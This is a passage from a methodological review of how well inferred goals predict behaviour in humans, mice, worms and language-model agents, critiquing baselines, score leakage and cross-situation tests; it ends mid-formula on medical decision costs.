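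The method comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It assigns probabilities to whole sequences of decisions, where a Boltzmann policy assigns them one decision at a time. On a road network, where each turn leads where the driver expects, the probability of a route depends only on its total reward:

p(route) ∝ exp(reward of route)

Suppose a driver can go left or right at a fork. The left road leads straight to the destination, while the right road splits into two, and all three routes are equally good. This formula gives each route a probability of 1/3. A Boltzmann policy with ordinary Q-values sees two equally good options at the fork, so it gives the left route 1/2 and the others 1/4 each. For a driver who uses all three equally often, the average log score per trip is −1.10 under the first model and −1.16 under the second, although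 both have the same reward. (The "soft" Q-values used for MEG remove the difference, because they count how many good options lie beyond each turn.)

A model trained on 25 drivers together describes a typical driver. Useful baselines for a claim about one of those drivers would be the fastest route and a model trained on the other 24.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, fit each participant separately. The 25 participants wore a headset and walked across a virtual room containing a path, red cubes and blue spheres. Depending on the task, the researchers told them to follow the path only, to also avoid the cubes or collect the spheres, or to do all three. Each person did each task four times, with a new path and a new arrangement of objects every time. The researchers inferred a reward from three of the trials and predicted the fourth,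 holding out each trial in turn. Each held-out trial therefore had a new layout but the same person and instructions.

Standard IRL struggles in a room with so many objects, because the number of possible states multiplies with each one. Zhang and colleagues used a modular planner that values each object separately and adds up the results:

Q(s,a) = Σ r γ^d

Here r is the reward for that kind of object, γ is the discount factor for that kind, and d is the object's distance after the action. With the average values for the task that combined all three aims, and distance counted in steps, an obstacle contributes −0.29 from one step away but only −0.09 from four. A marker on the path contributes 0.37 from one step away and 0.31 from four. The modeled walker therefore responds to obstacles mainly when they are close, but to path markers from farther away as well. It never plans an order in which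 to visit the objects, so the planning takes little enough computation to do while walking.

The score was the average angle between the model's chosen direction and the person's actual one, so lower is better.

| Model | Path only | Path and obstacles | Path and targets | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bayesian IRL | 53.9° | 53.4° | 59.9° | 51.1° |
| Instructed aims, equally weighted | 17.7° | 27.7° | 30.0° | 29.8° |
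| Inferred rewards, γ fixed at 0.99 | 18.2° | 27.6° | 28.6° | 31.6° |
| Inferred rewards and discount factors | 17.9° | 27.4° | 27.0° | 27.7° |

The model in the second row tests a goal that was not inferred from behavior. It takes the aims from the instructions, gives each a reward of 1 or −1, and fits only the discount factors. It did almost as well as the full model in the first two tasks, and two or three degrees worse in the others. The paper says that the full model beats all the others, but in the path-only task the error was 0.3° lower with the instructed aims, a difference smaller than the standard errors. Most of the predictive success therefore came from the instructed aims and a workable planner, and inferring how much each person cared about each aim added a little.

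A random direction would be off by 90° on average, so all these models predict better than chance. But every baseline in the study includes a goal. People mostly keep walking the way they are already going, so a model that repeats the last direction might also have done well. Without a comparison to that model or to a behavioral clone, it is hard to say how much of the accuracy depends on goals.

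The researchers also chose the grid square size that gave the best results, which is a possible source of leakage. Any leakage is probably minor, since they report similar performance for any size close to the length of a human stride.

In a test similar to a predictive check, Zhang and colleagues also used each model to simulate walks through the whole room and counted the objects hit. The full model's counts were the closest to the human counts overall.

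The researchers also made a comparison that helps assess whether the rewards belong to the person or only to the task. They combined the rewards inferred from the two-aim tasks and compared them with those inferred when people pursued all three aims. The averages were very close, at 0.177 and 0.180 for targets and 0.415 and 0.422 for obstacles. Rewards for objects that the instructions didn't mention were not similarly stable. The agreement is encouraging, but it is between group averages of inferred numbers. Predicting each person's movements in the three-aim task from their two-aim rewards would have been a stronger test.

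### Board games and the individual player

In board games the goal is known, so researchers can concentrate on the planner. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* (Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma, 2023) studies a version of four-in-a-row, in which players take turns placing pieces and try to line up four. The researchers' planning model searches ahead using a rough evaluation of each position. They also trained neural networks with no built-in search to predict moves, using data from nearly 11 million games.

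The researchers used the best network to estimate the ceiling. They looked at where it predicted moves better than the planning model, and used the differences to add three extensions to the model, including a bias in opening moves. All three changed how the simulated player pursues a win, but not its goal. As with the pooled lottery answers, this ceiling is for people in general, not for any one player.

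Chess researchers have built models that predict a single player's moves without inferring a goal. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2022), McIlroy-Young and colleagues took Maia, a model trained to imitate many people's play, and trained it further on one player's games. The personalized model predicted that player's moves better than the general one did. The researchers could also use such models to identify who had played an anonymous set of games.

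Nearly everyone in these games is trying to win, so the improvement must come mostly from the player's skill, style and habits. A personal clone is therefore a harder baseline than a general one for any claim about an individual. If a proposed goal predicts a person better than a clone of the average player but worse than a clone of that person, the tester has probably found the right goal but not how the person pursues it.

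### Machine theory of mind

Inverse planning requires someone to write down a planner. Machine theory of mind instead trains a neural network to predict behavior from examples of many agents. Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues introduced the approach in 2018 with ToMnet, which used an agent's past behavior to predict what it would do, even when that agent had not been in the training data. ToMnet summarizes each agent as a list of unlabeled numbers, so a tester can't read a goal off the list or change the goal and see what the network then predicts.

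Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, address this by having the network output labeled estimates of an agent's preferences and beliefs. Their simulated pedestrians walk to one of 24 destinations, such as places to eat or attend class. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and may wrongly believe that some places are closed. The network receives ten of the pedestrian's past trips, five recent ones and the start of the current one. It estimates the pedestrian's preferences and beliefs, then predicts the destination using only those estimates and the current path.

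The researchers trained the network on 2,040 trips by 15 pedestrians. They tested it on 480 other trips by the same pedestrians and 480 trips by 15 new ones, whose preferences they had drawn independently. The table shows how often the network's top prediction of the destination was right, compared with that of a network given only the current path.

| Share of path seen | Structured, familiar agents | Structured, new agents | Path only, familiar agents | Path only, new agents |
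|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 5.4% |
| 30% | 24.1% | 23.5% | 16.5% | 16.7% |
| 50% | 36.3% | 36.1% | 28.0% | 26.5% |
| 70% | 45.5% | 46.0% | 36.4% | 38.0% |
| 90% | 58.5% | 60.4% | 51.5% | 50.6% |
| 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% | 44.4% | 45.7% |

A random guess would be right 4.2% of the time. Accuracy falls slightly at the end because the networks average over all the steps of a path, which gives the final position less weight.

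The new agents were probably easier to predict than the familiar ones, which may be why the structured network did not seem to do worse on them. Guessing an agent's most frequent past destination was right 12.3% of the time for familiar agents and 15.4% for new ones. An inverse-planning model that combines past visits with a Boltzmann planner was also more accurate for new agents, at 40.4% compared with 34.8% at the halfway point. The structured network was 1.5 percentage points ahead of that model for familiar agents and 4.3 points behind it for new ones, so familiarity may have helped the network. Raw accuracy doesn't show this because it doesn't account for how predictable the agents are, which is also why error rates can mislead without a ceiling.

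With the whole path visible, the inverse-planning model reached 93.1% for familiar agents, compared with 55.6% for the network. The model's planner closely matches how the simulated pedestrians walk, but no one has a planner that matches real people this closely.

### New agents are not new situations

The new pedestrians walk around the same map as the old ones and choose among the same 24 places by the same rule. The network is also given their past trips before it predicts anything. The test therefore measures whether the network can recognize a new individual's preferences, given what it has learned about such pedestrians in general, but not whether those preferences would still predict that individual's behavior after the map changes.

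A predictor can work for new agents but fail in new situations, or the reverse. Suppose a network has learned that pedestrians who turn down a certain street usually go to the library. Its predictions work for new pedestrians as long as they behave like the old ones, but fail when the street closes. GRAIL, which learns a policy for each known goal, has much the same limitation when the environment changes. In contrast, a reward inferred from one mouse may predict that mouse well in ten new mazes but be useless for another mouse that prefers a different food. Attributing a goal to a particular system requires evidence that the goal predicts that system's behavior in new situations.

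Doering and colleagues tested one kind of change by editing the network's estimate of a pedestrian's preferences or beliefs halfway through a trip, making the same edit in the simulator, and comparing the resulting destinations. The network's top prediction matched the simulated pedestrian's new destination in 6–22% of cases, and its top five included it in 33–47%. Random guessing would give about 4% and 21%. Perfect agreement was impossible because the simulator picks at random among several suitable places. Still, the network predicts a pedestrian much less accurately after their preferences or beliefs change, even on a familiar map.

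Including beliefs in the network made little difference to ordinary prediction, and a version without them scored within one percentage point of the full one. Pedestrians in the main simulation believed that at most five of the 24 places were closed, so a wrong belief seldom affected where they went.

### What a tester can borrow

The planners in studies of observers can be used to test actors' goals, although the studies themselves don't do this. In their third experiment, Baker and colleagues predicted new paths from the posterior predictive distribution, as a predictive check does, and compared the predictions with people's expectations. To test an actor's goal, we would compare the predictions with the path the actor takes.

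Planners with changing goals or subgoals are useful for agents that a single fixed goal describes badly, such as the maze network that headed sometimes for the cheese and sometimes for the corner. But a long enough list of subgoals can fit any path, so Baker and colleagues make each extra subgoal less probable in advance and look for the same detour from different starting points. Someone who passes through a shop on the way home from work may have wandered off course. If they also pass through it on the way home from the doctor's, they probably meant to go there.

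Inferring beliefs and goals together matters most when a single action has two explanations. Suppose the Korean truck is worth 6 to the student, and the extra walking needed to look behind the building subtracts 2. If the Mexican truck is worth 10, the student should look only if the chance of finding it there is above 50%. If it is worth 16, a chance above 20% is enough. An observer therefore can't tell from one detour whether the student likes Mexican food and is fairly sure of finding it, or loves it and is less sure.

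The tester can separate them by controlling the belief. If the tester posts a notice that the Mexican truck comes on 30% of days, looking gains the first student 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 on average, which is too little to justify looking, and the second 0.3 × 10 = 3. The first should now stop at the Korean truck, while the second should still go to look. The tester could not have derived this experiment from a model that assumes the student always knows where the trucks are.

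The walking study shows that it is practical to fit a reward to one person from a few minutes of behavior. With only about 100 data points per trial, Zhang and colleagues found clear differences between people who had received the same instructions. A tester could check whether those differences are real features of the individuals by predicting each person's held-out trial twice, once with that person's own reward and once with the average reward of the other 24. If the personal reward doesn't predict better, the study has not yet found a goal specific to that person rather than one common to people in general.

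## Tests on animal behavior

Researchers can't tell mice what to aim for, as Zhang and colleagues could with their walkers, so they have to infer the animals' goals from their behavior. Those goals may change within minutes as a mouse drinks, tires or grows curious. Several groups have used the same recording of mice in a labyrinth to test methods that allow for such changes.

Matthew Rosenberg and colleagues, who published the recording in 2021, let ten water-restricted mice move freely through the labyrinth for seven hours in the dark. The labyrinth has 127 nodes: 63 junctions and 64 dead ends. One dead end had a water port that gave a drink at most once every 90 seconds, and the entrance led back to the home cage. Another ten mice, which were not water-restricted, explored the labyrinth with no port. At each node a mouse can go left, go right, reverse or stay, so guessing at random among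 these four options has a log score of −1.39.

### Four ways for a goal to change

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, introduced dynamic IRL (DIRL), which treats the reward as a blend of a few "goal maps":

rₜ(s) = α₁,ₜ u₁(s) + α₂,ₜ u₂(s) + …

Each map u assigns a fixed reward to every node, and its weight α drifts slightly from one second to the next. With two maps, the weight of the water map started high and then fell. After about six seconds, home had become more rewarding than the water port.

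The weights change in the same way on every trip, so the method needs trips that unfold similarly. Ashwood and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to select 200 similar trips, then fitted the model to 160 and held out 40. Because the held-out trips were also selected for similarity, the score shows how well DIRL predicts a typical trip, but not how well it would predict whatever a mouse does next.

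Hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL) replaces the drifting blend with separate rewards, called intentions, only one of which is active at a time. In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) model switches between intentions as a Markov chain, so the chance of a switch depends only on the current intention. They fitted HIQL to the same 200 trips and found a "thirsty" intention that leads to the port and a "tired" one that leads to the entrance. HIQL predicted held-out trips better than DIRL, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that goals probably change in steps.

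The comparison is weak evidence that goals change in steps. In Zhu and colleagues' simulated grid world, HIQL beat DIRL even when each had a single intention and could not switch, so at least part of HIQL's advantage came from something other than switching. They also ran HIQL from ten random starting points and kept the run with the best test score. If chance made those scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of ten would score about 0.03 better than a typical run.

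SWIRL (switching IRL), described in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency for Characterizing Animal Behaviors* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025), adds history by letting the chance of a switch depend on the mouse's location and letting rewards depend on its recent locations. A mouse still near the port has probably just drunk and is likely to want something else, while one far away may be getting thirsty again. The drawback is a much larger table of states, which grows from 127 to 16,129 when each state includes two locations instead of one.

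PRISM, the model Sheng and colleagues tested in a gridworld, uses a recurrent network to summarize the trajectory so far and weight each intention at every step. It can in principle represent thirst or fatigue that builds up over a long time. For SWIRL and PRISM, the researchers cut the recording into 238 trajectories of 500 steps instead of selecting similar trips. This gives 119,000 decisions, compared with about 4,000 for DIRL.

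In five-fold cross-validation on these trajectories, SWIRL had a held-out log score of −0.73 per decision, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.48 for the action the mouse took. PRISM scored −0.65 (a probability of 0.52) with three intentions and −0.87 (0.42) with one.

### Rewards that can copy any behavior

HIQL and PRISM give every action at every node its own reward. With that much freedom, a reward function can reproduce any set of action frequencies. Suppose a mouse at some junction goes left 60% of the time, right 30% and back 10%. We can set each Q-value to the logarithm of the action's frequency and work backwards to the reward:

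r(s,a) = ln p(a|s) − γ max_b ln p(b|s′)

Here s′ is the node the action leads to. A Boltzmann planner with β = 1 then gives exactly 60%, 30% and 10%. The same method works at every node at once, whatever the mouse was trying to do, as long as no frequency is zero.

PRISM's score of −0.87 with one intention is therefore about what we would expect from a simple behavioral clone, a table of how often the mice took each action at each node. With more intentions, PRISM mixes several such tables. Its score on the same maze can't show that the mice pursue the inferred rewards, because tables without rewards could make the same predictions. Ke and colleagues describe a suitable model for comparison, a standard one in neuroscience that switches between patterns of movement. They note that this model amounts to behavioral cloning without a reward in a maze where the outcome of each action is certain.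 Sheng and colleagues compared PRISM only with other IRL methods.

Blocking a corridor would tell the two apart, since only a planner could work out a new route to the port. DIRL's claim is easier to test because DIRL allows only one reward per node at any time, so it can't reproduce every pattern of behavior.

### A score that includes the answer

As Sheng and colleagues describe the labyrinth version of PRISM, the network takes the mouse's current node and action at each step as input and outputs the weights of the intentions for that same step. If the held-out score uses those weights, it also has the problem that it does not test a forecast of the action, because the action helped determine the weights.

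Suppose the earlier steps give an 80% probability that a mouse is thirsty and 20% that it is tired. At the next junction, a thirsty mouse goes left with probability 0.9 and a tired one with probability 0.2. The forecast for left is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

The mouse goes right, which had a probability of 0.24, so the log score is −1.43. We therefore lower the probability that it is thirsty to 33%. If we score the same move with the updated weights, right gets a probability of 0.57 and the log score improves to −0.57. If the mouse had gone left, the same procedure would have given left a probability of 0.86. These two probabilities add up to 1.43 instead of 1, so they can't be a forecast.

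A tester can also use this sum as a check by feeding the network each available action in turn, recording the probability the model gives to that action, and adding up the probabilities. The total is always 1 for a clean model.

In a clean version, the network would receive the earlier nodes and actions and the current node, but not the current action:

p(aₜ | past) = Σₖ wₖ(s₁, a₁, …, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, sₜ) πₖ(aₜ|sₜ)

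Here wₖ is the weight of intention k and πₖ is its policy. After scoring the action, the tester can use that action to update the weights for the next step. For a Markov chain such as HIQL's, the forward algorithm, a standard recursion, computes this update exactly.

This leakage gets worse as the number of intentions grows, because there are more policies to choose from once the action is known. The right-hand column below shows the worst case for a mouse that picks among four actions at random, where the weights always go to the intention that best fits the action just taken. With four intentions, each can predict a different action.

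| Intentions | PRISM in the labyrinth | Random mouse, worst leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.871 | −1.386 |
| 2 | −0.760 | −0.693 |
| 3 | −0.646 | −0.347 |
| 4 | −0.587 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.546 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.521 | 0 |

Without access to the action being predicted, the score for the random mouse would stay at −1.386 throughout. PRISM's true inflation is probably much smaller than the worst case, because Sheng and colleagues penalized rapid changes of intention in the labyrinth. They also mention a variant whose intentions depend only on the previous step, which had a comparable log-likelihood in preliminary experiments. Access to the action also doesn't guarantee a good score, since a Transformer that replaced the recurrent network and received the same input scored −0.871, no better than a single intention. PRISM may predict mouse behavior well, but its lead of 0.08 over SWIRL is not yet evidence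 that it predicts better than SWIRL.

### How many goals?

Even with clean scores, a model with more intentions may predict better without any of them being a goal. Imagine a mouse with no destination that walks round a ring, keeping its direction 90% of the time and turning round 10% of the time. If the state records only the mouse's square, steps in both directions are equally common, so a model with one reward scores −0.693. A model with a "clockwise" and a "counterclockwise" intention scores −0.325 on held-out steps, with no leakage, and both intentions are stable and easy to name.

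Something similar could happen in the labyrinth, where you can't tell from a node alone which way the mouse came from. A mouse moving outward may tend to keep moving outward whether or not it wants to go home. Adding the previous node to a model with one reward would show how much of the improvement comes from this tendency.

With six intentions, PRISM scored −0.512 on the training data, only slightly better than on the held-out data, so overfitting is not the main reason its score keeps rising. Leaving aside any leakage, the extra intentions probably capture real regularities, but these could be habits, differences between mice or ways of moving. Sheng and colleagues also applied PRISM to recordings of robot arms steered by people. Its held-out score there rose from −2.52 with one intention to −0.82 with six and showed no sign of leveling off. From five intentions on, the segments became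 too short to interpret, and the added intentions captured brief adjustments of the gripper.

Researchers therefore use other criteria to choose the number. Ashwood and colleagues chose two goal maps because the score began to level off at two and a third map repeated the water map. Zhu and colleagues also chose two, using a criterion that penalizes extra parameters. Sheng and colleagues chose three, partly because the task has two obvious events, drinking and going home, and they left a third intention for exploration. The smaller numbers may be partly due to the preselected trips, since the clustering could have removed much of the wandering.

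Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, question whether behavior divides into discrete units. They model it as a changing mixture of reusable "motifs", several of which can be active at once. In the labyrinth, however, they started from an existing division into water seeking, home seeking and exploration, so their results there don't independently test the number of goals. They also compared the rewards they inferred with an idealized map that rewards only the water port during water seeking, only the home cage during home seeking, and every location slightly during exploration. Their rewards had a correlation of about 0.4 with this map, and the correlation was similar for the previously inferred rewards that they treated as ground truth.

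The ten mice that were not short of water provide better evidence for a thirst goal than the number of intentions does. For these mice, Ashwood and colleagues inferred almost the same reward at the water node's location as at the average node, and Zhu and colleagues found an "exploring" intention in place of the thirsty one. But these mice also had no water port, so either the lack of thirst or the lack of water could explain the difference. A better test would be to move the port while the mice are thirsty, let them find it, and predict their new routes by moving only the water reward to the new node.

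### Ten mice or one

The 238 trajectories come from all ten mice, about 24 from each. If the folds are random, nearly every mouse contributes to both the training and the test data, and a held-out trajectory may fall within minutes of a training one. The score then measures how well a shared model predicts mice it was trained on. It doesn't show that any single mouse has all three intentions, since some mice could mainly explore while others mainly fetch water. Supporting a claim about one mouse requires fitting a model to some of that mouse's trajectories and testing it on the others.

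Zhu and colleagues came closer to this with a different task. Nine mice chose between two spouts, one of which gave water. Once a mouse had made at least 20 choices and was getting 75% right, the water moved to the other spout. The data cover 64 sessions of about 87 trials each. They fitted HIQL to each mouse separately and compared its held-out score with that of a standard learning model for this task. Models with several intentions predicted substantially better than models with one.

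They describe three intentions. In "exploitation", the mouse stays after a reward and switches after an error, and it chooses correctly 86% of the time. In "disengaged", it usually stays after a reward but picks at random after an error, and its accuracy falls to 64%. In "exploration", it tends to switch after either outcome, and its accuracy is 56%. But a thirsty mouse presumably wants water throughout, so the three intentions could just as well be three planners with the same goal. The method can't distinguish these possibilities because it assigns a separate reward to each action after each recent history of choices and outcomes.

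The individual fits are not fully independent either. Each started from a fit to all nine mice, and Zhu and colleagues chose the length of the history and the number of intentions from the pooled data. If the shared fit included sessions that were later held out, information about those sessions could have leaked into the individual fits. Zhu and colleagues also found that the mice behaved alike, so, as with the walkers, a mouse's own model may predict its behavior no better than a model fitted to the other mice.

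### Worms on a temperature gradient

Researchers can more easily change what an animal wants when they study nematode worms, which are about a millimeter long. In *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* (2018), Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues raised worms at 20°C, with or without food, then put 80–150 at a time on a plate that was warmer at one end. Fed worms move toward the temperature they grew up in, and starved ones move away from it.

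A worm doesn't know its position on the plate, so the researchers described its state by the temperature and how fast the temperature is changing. Their model combines a goal with inertia:

p(s′|s) ∝ P(s′|s) exp(v(s′))

P is the probability of reaching state s′ if the worm keeps moving as before, with some noise, and v is the value of that state. If inertia makes two states equally likely and one has a value higher by 1, the worm in the model moves to the higher-valued state 73% of the time. If v is the same everywhere, the model describes a worm with no goal. Zhang and colleagues' walking study lacked this kind of baseline.

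In cross-validation, a model that used temperature and its rate of change predicted the behavior of fed worms significantly better than one that used temperature alone (p = 0.0002). Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that fed worms use both. But the rate of change would help to predict the next temperature even if a worm were just drifting in one direction. They also calculated the rate of change with a smoothing filter that usually includes later measurements, which would give the model information about the temperature it was meant to predict. Comparing the full model with one that assumes only that the worm keeps drifting in the same direction, with both using only past temperatures, would address both problems.

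Other evidence makes their conclusion more plausible. Simulated worms that followed the inferred values gathered around 20°C whether they started at 15, 20 or 25°C. Worms without AFD neurons, which earlier studies had found to respond to temperature changes, lost the strategy of heading directly for the preferred temperature, but worms without ASI neurons kept it. The researchers used three plates, centered on 17, 20 and 23°C, so they could have run a stronger prediction test by inferring the values from two plates and predicting the worms' movements on the third.

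### Comparing inferred rewards with dopamine

Brain recordings may help choose between rewards that predict behavior equally well. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) used data from mice that explored an arena without explicit reward while researchers measured dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region. An earlier study had divided the behavior into short units such as grooming and sniffing. Wu and colleagues treated the current unit as the state and the next as the action, with ten possibilities for each, and inferred rewards from 159 sequences.

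The average inferred reward correlated with the average dopamine level at around 0.3, so it accounts for about 9% of the variation in dopamine. Even this modest correlation is interesting because the inference did not use the dopamine measurements. The two distributions also have similar shapes, but this is less independent evidence, because Wu and colleagues chose a skewed family of rewards in light of what neuroscientists already knew about dopamine.

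A low correlation would not refute the inferred reward. Dopamine may signal a reward prediction error, which is how much better things turned out than the animal expected:

prediction error = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The reward prediction error is r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the reward, γ is the discount factor and V is the expected return from a state. This is the original reward with potential-based shaping, using V as the potential, so a far-sighted Boltzmann agent would behave the same under either reward. Dopamine could therefore match one reward that explains the behavior but correlate poorly with another that explains it equally well. Wu and colleagues don't claim to recover a unique reward.

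A correlation of 0.3 between the inferred reward and dopamine also doesn't show that the mice were pursuing that reward. The method tends to assign high rewards to transitions that the mice make often, and dopamine might be higher during those transitions simply because they are common. Researchers could test whether the inferred reward adds anything by checking how well transition frequency alone correlates with dopamine.

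## Tests on language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that picks actions for a program to carry out. Researchers can put it in exactly the same situation as many times as they like, which they can't do with a mouse. They also know what goal they gave it and can inspect its internal activations. Even so, few studies have tested an inferred goal by how well it predicts the same agent's actions in new situations.

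### Predicting moves in a grid

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* comes close to the full procedure. The agent is gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. It sees a text drawing of a 9-by-9 grid and has to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal square. There are 142 possible states, counting whether the agent has the key and whether the door is open. At each step the model sees the whole grid but none of its earlier moves, reasons in writing, and then goes left, right, up or down. Only the current state and chance can therefore affect its choice, which is seldom true of animals. The researchers recorded 200 trajectories containing 3,194 decisions.

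They gave every state a value g, calculated as a weighted sum of the model's internal activations in that state. They then chose the weights that best explained the model's actions under a one-step Boltzmann planner:

p(a|s) ∝ exp(β g(s′))

Here s′ is the state that action a leads to, and β is 1. The researchers fitted one set of values to the actions the model chose when it had to answer at once, and another to the actions it chose after reasoning. In held-out states, the most probable action under the fitted values matched the model's choice 29.2% of the time when it answered at once and 45.2% of the time after reasoning. Random guessing among the four actions would be right 25% of the time.

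According to the paper's appendix, the researchers split the data by state, so all visits to a given state were either held out or used for fitting. A memorized table of states and actions would therefore not help predict the held-out moves. But all the states belong to one fixed layout, so the scores can't show whether the values would predict the model's moves in another maze.

Two simple methods might predict the agent's moves better than the inferred values do. One is to always predict the action the model chose most often before reasoning. It chose some actions much more often than others, so this rule could well beat 29.2%. For the same reason, the researchers caution against comparing the two accuracies directly. The other method is to assume that the agent takes the shortest route to the goal in the prompt. When the researchers interrupted the model's reasoning at many points in a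 subset of the trajectories, the action it favored was on a shortest path 76.7% of the time. This method would therefore probably predict more than 45.2% of the agent's moves, unless equally short routes are very common.

Information about the held-out action can also leak into its prediction. The values used after reasoning come from activations recorded just before the model acts. A move into a wall leads back to the current state, so if one of the four moves would hit a wall, activations from just before the held-out action help to predict that action. This probably improves the prediction only slightly, because the value of staying put gives little information about which other move the model will choose. Taking the activations from separate runs would remove the problem.

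As a control, the researchers fitted the same kind of value model to optimal actions instead of the agent's own. In a separate test on a grid with four rooms, this raised accuracy from 45.4% to 96.0%. The activations therefore contain enough information to rank the moves by usefulness, and a one-step planner can express that ranking. The poor fit to the agent's actions must have another cause, such as randomness in its choices or mistakes during its reasoning. Rerunning the model many times in each state would show how much of the poor fit is due to randomness.

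### Splitting the regret

The paper also uses the inferred values to study why the agent chooses badly. A decoder trained on the agent's activations estimates which state the agent believes it is in. An action's expected regret is the value it loses compared with the best action in each possible state, averaged over those states.

Suppose the decoder gives a 60% probability to square A, where going left is worth 1 and going right is worth 0, and a 40% probability to square B, where the values are reversed. The agent goes right, so its expected regret is 0.6. Given this belief, going left is worth 0.6 on average and going right is worth 0.4. The difference of 0.2 is the belief-action gap, the part of the regret the agent could have avoided without learning more. The other 0.4 is the value of information, the average gain over going left if the agent learned its true square before choosing.

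| Average over all 3,194 decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of information | 0.214 | 0.314 |

The paper concludes that reasoning makes the agent's actions more consistent with its beliefs, even though the decoded beliefs become less precise. But the measured gap between beliefs and actions depends on values that predict the agent's actions poorly, especially before reasoning. If those values are wrong, sensible actions can look inconsistent. Part of the drop in the gap after reasoning may only mean that the values used after reasoning fit the agent better.

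The decoded uncertainty may also come more from the decoder than from the agent, which can read its position off the grid. The decoder identified the agent's exact square in only 34.8% of held-out cases before reasoning and 13.1% after it. Yet when the researchers asked the model whether neighboring squares were walls, it was right 93.9% of the time, even in a set of states chosen to study its failures.

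### A wrong map or a wrong goal?

An agent may pursue the right goal while being mistaken about its surroundings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests this with the same model on grids of different sizes. The researchers decoded a map of the whole grid from the model's activations from before it reasoned, then worked out the best moves on that map. They found that 82.5% of the model's actions were optimal on the decoded map, including 57.9% of the actions that were mistakes on the real map.

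This suggests that many of the mistakes came from wrong beliefs, but the real map still predicted the agent better overall. Averaged over the five grid sizes, 86.9% of its actions were optimal on the real map. The 57.9% also needs a baseline, since a wrong move would sometimes be optimal by chance on a map with unrelated errors. The researchers could estimate how often this happens by randomly shifting the agent and the goal on the real map by as much as the decoder typically misplaces them.

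They also tried accepting an action if it was optimal for any of several likely positions of the agent and the goal. This raised accuracy above the accuracy achieved with the real map. But more candidate positions permit more actions, so the comparison needs a correction such as Selten's, which subtracts the share of outcomes that a theory permits from its accuracy.

Another of their experiments tests a rival goal using mazes with two equally short routes, one of which has a useless key on it. If the model's only goal is to reach the goal square, the key should not affect which route it takes, but it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. The researchers also ran the mazes without the key, but they report how much the paths overlapped, not how often the model took the route where the key had been, so it may have preferred that route anyway. In other mazes, where the key was again useless, 75%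 of the model's mistaken moves took it toward the key, which makes some attraction to keys more plausible.

### From one game to another

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) report a more demanding test in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They inferred what three models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) valued in one game and used the result to predict the models' choices in another.

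In each round of a game, the model and a scripted partner choose a number from 0 to 10. In a public goods game, the number is a contribution that lowers the giver's earnings but raises the total earned. In a collective-risk game, both players may take a loss if contributions fall short of a threshold. In a common-pool game, the players draw on a shared stock that can collapse. The prompt includes the partner's rule, which removes most of the uncertainty about what the model expects the partner to do.

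The reward function is

U = [θₘ((1 − θₐ)X + θₐY) − θₑ|X − Y| + θᵥE] / 10

X is the model's own earnings, Y is the partner's, and E is the effect on a fictional environment. θₘ, θₑ and θᵥ are the model's weights on money, equality and the environment, and θₐ is the share of the money weight that goes to the partner's earnings. If θₐ = 0 and all the weight is on money, only the model's own earnings count.

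The planner is imperfect in several ways. It sometimes looks ahead to the end of the game and sometimes only one step, may discount later rewards, and follows a Boltzmann rule. It can also favor repeating its last action, and it occasionally chooses at random. Abels and colleagues fitted the planner and the reward together, then tested them on scenarios whose repetitions had all been held out of the fitting.

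They also gave the models personas, such as someone who cares only about the environment, and translated each persona into target weights. The inferred rewards predicted choices on held-out scenarios better than the target weights did, even when the researchers paired the target weights with the same flexible planner and refitted it. The improvement therefore came from changing the reward. However, the models received the personas in words, so some of the improvement may come from correcting the researchers' translation of those words into weights.

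To test prediction across games, Abels and colleagues fitted the reward and planner to one game and used them unchanged to predict behavior in another. The baseline was a nearly perfect planner that pursued the persona's target weights. The transferred model was usually at least as accurate as the baseline, including in every transfer to the collective-risk game. Its log score was always better, but mainly because the baseline gave almost no probability to any action except the best one.

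This is good evidence that something the researchers inferred carries over to new rules. It is less clear how much of the predictive accuracy comes from the inferred goal, because the planner's settings carried over as well. The researchers could separate the two by keeping the planner and swapping in the reward inferred for a different persona. If predictions hardly got worse, that would suggest most of the accuracy came from the planner.

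The inferred goals also varied with the game. For the persona that cared only about the environment, the average weight on the environment was 0.985 in the collective-risk game, 0.879 in the public goods game and 0.423 in the common-pool game. In the common-pool game, restraint can protect both the stock and the player's earnings, so the same choices may fit several goals.

### Do stated preferences predict behavior?

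Researchers can ask a language model about its preferences instead of inferring them, but its answers may not predict its behavior in other situations. Abels and colleagues gave the same models 15 standard or newly designed choice tasks, such as dividing money between themselves and someone else. Without a persona, all three models weighted their own and the other person's money about equally in these tasks, but gave almost all the weight to their own in the games. Predictions based on the choice tasks underestimated how much the models would earn for themselves, even in the last round, when there were no later rounds to consider.

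Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, found a similar mismatch in medical decisions. They asked each model for the probability that a patient had a disease and, separately, whether it would diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision. If the probability is p, the three expected costs are

diagnose: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm
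rule out: p × cost of a missed case
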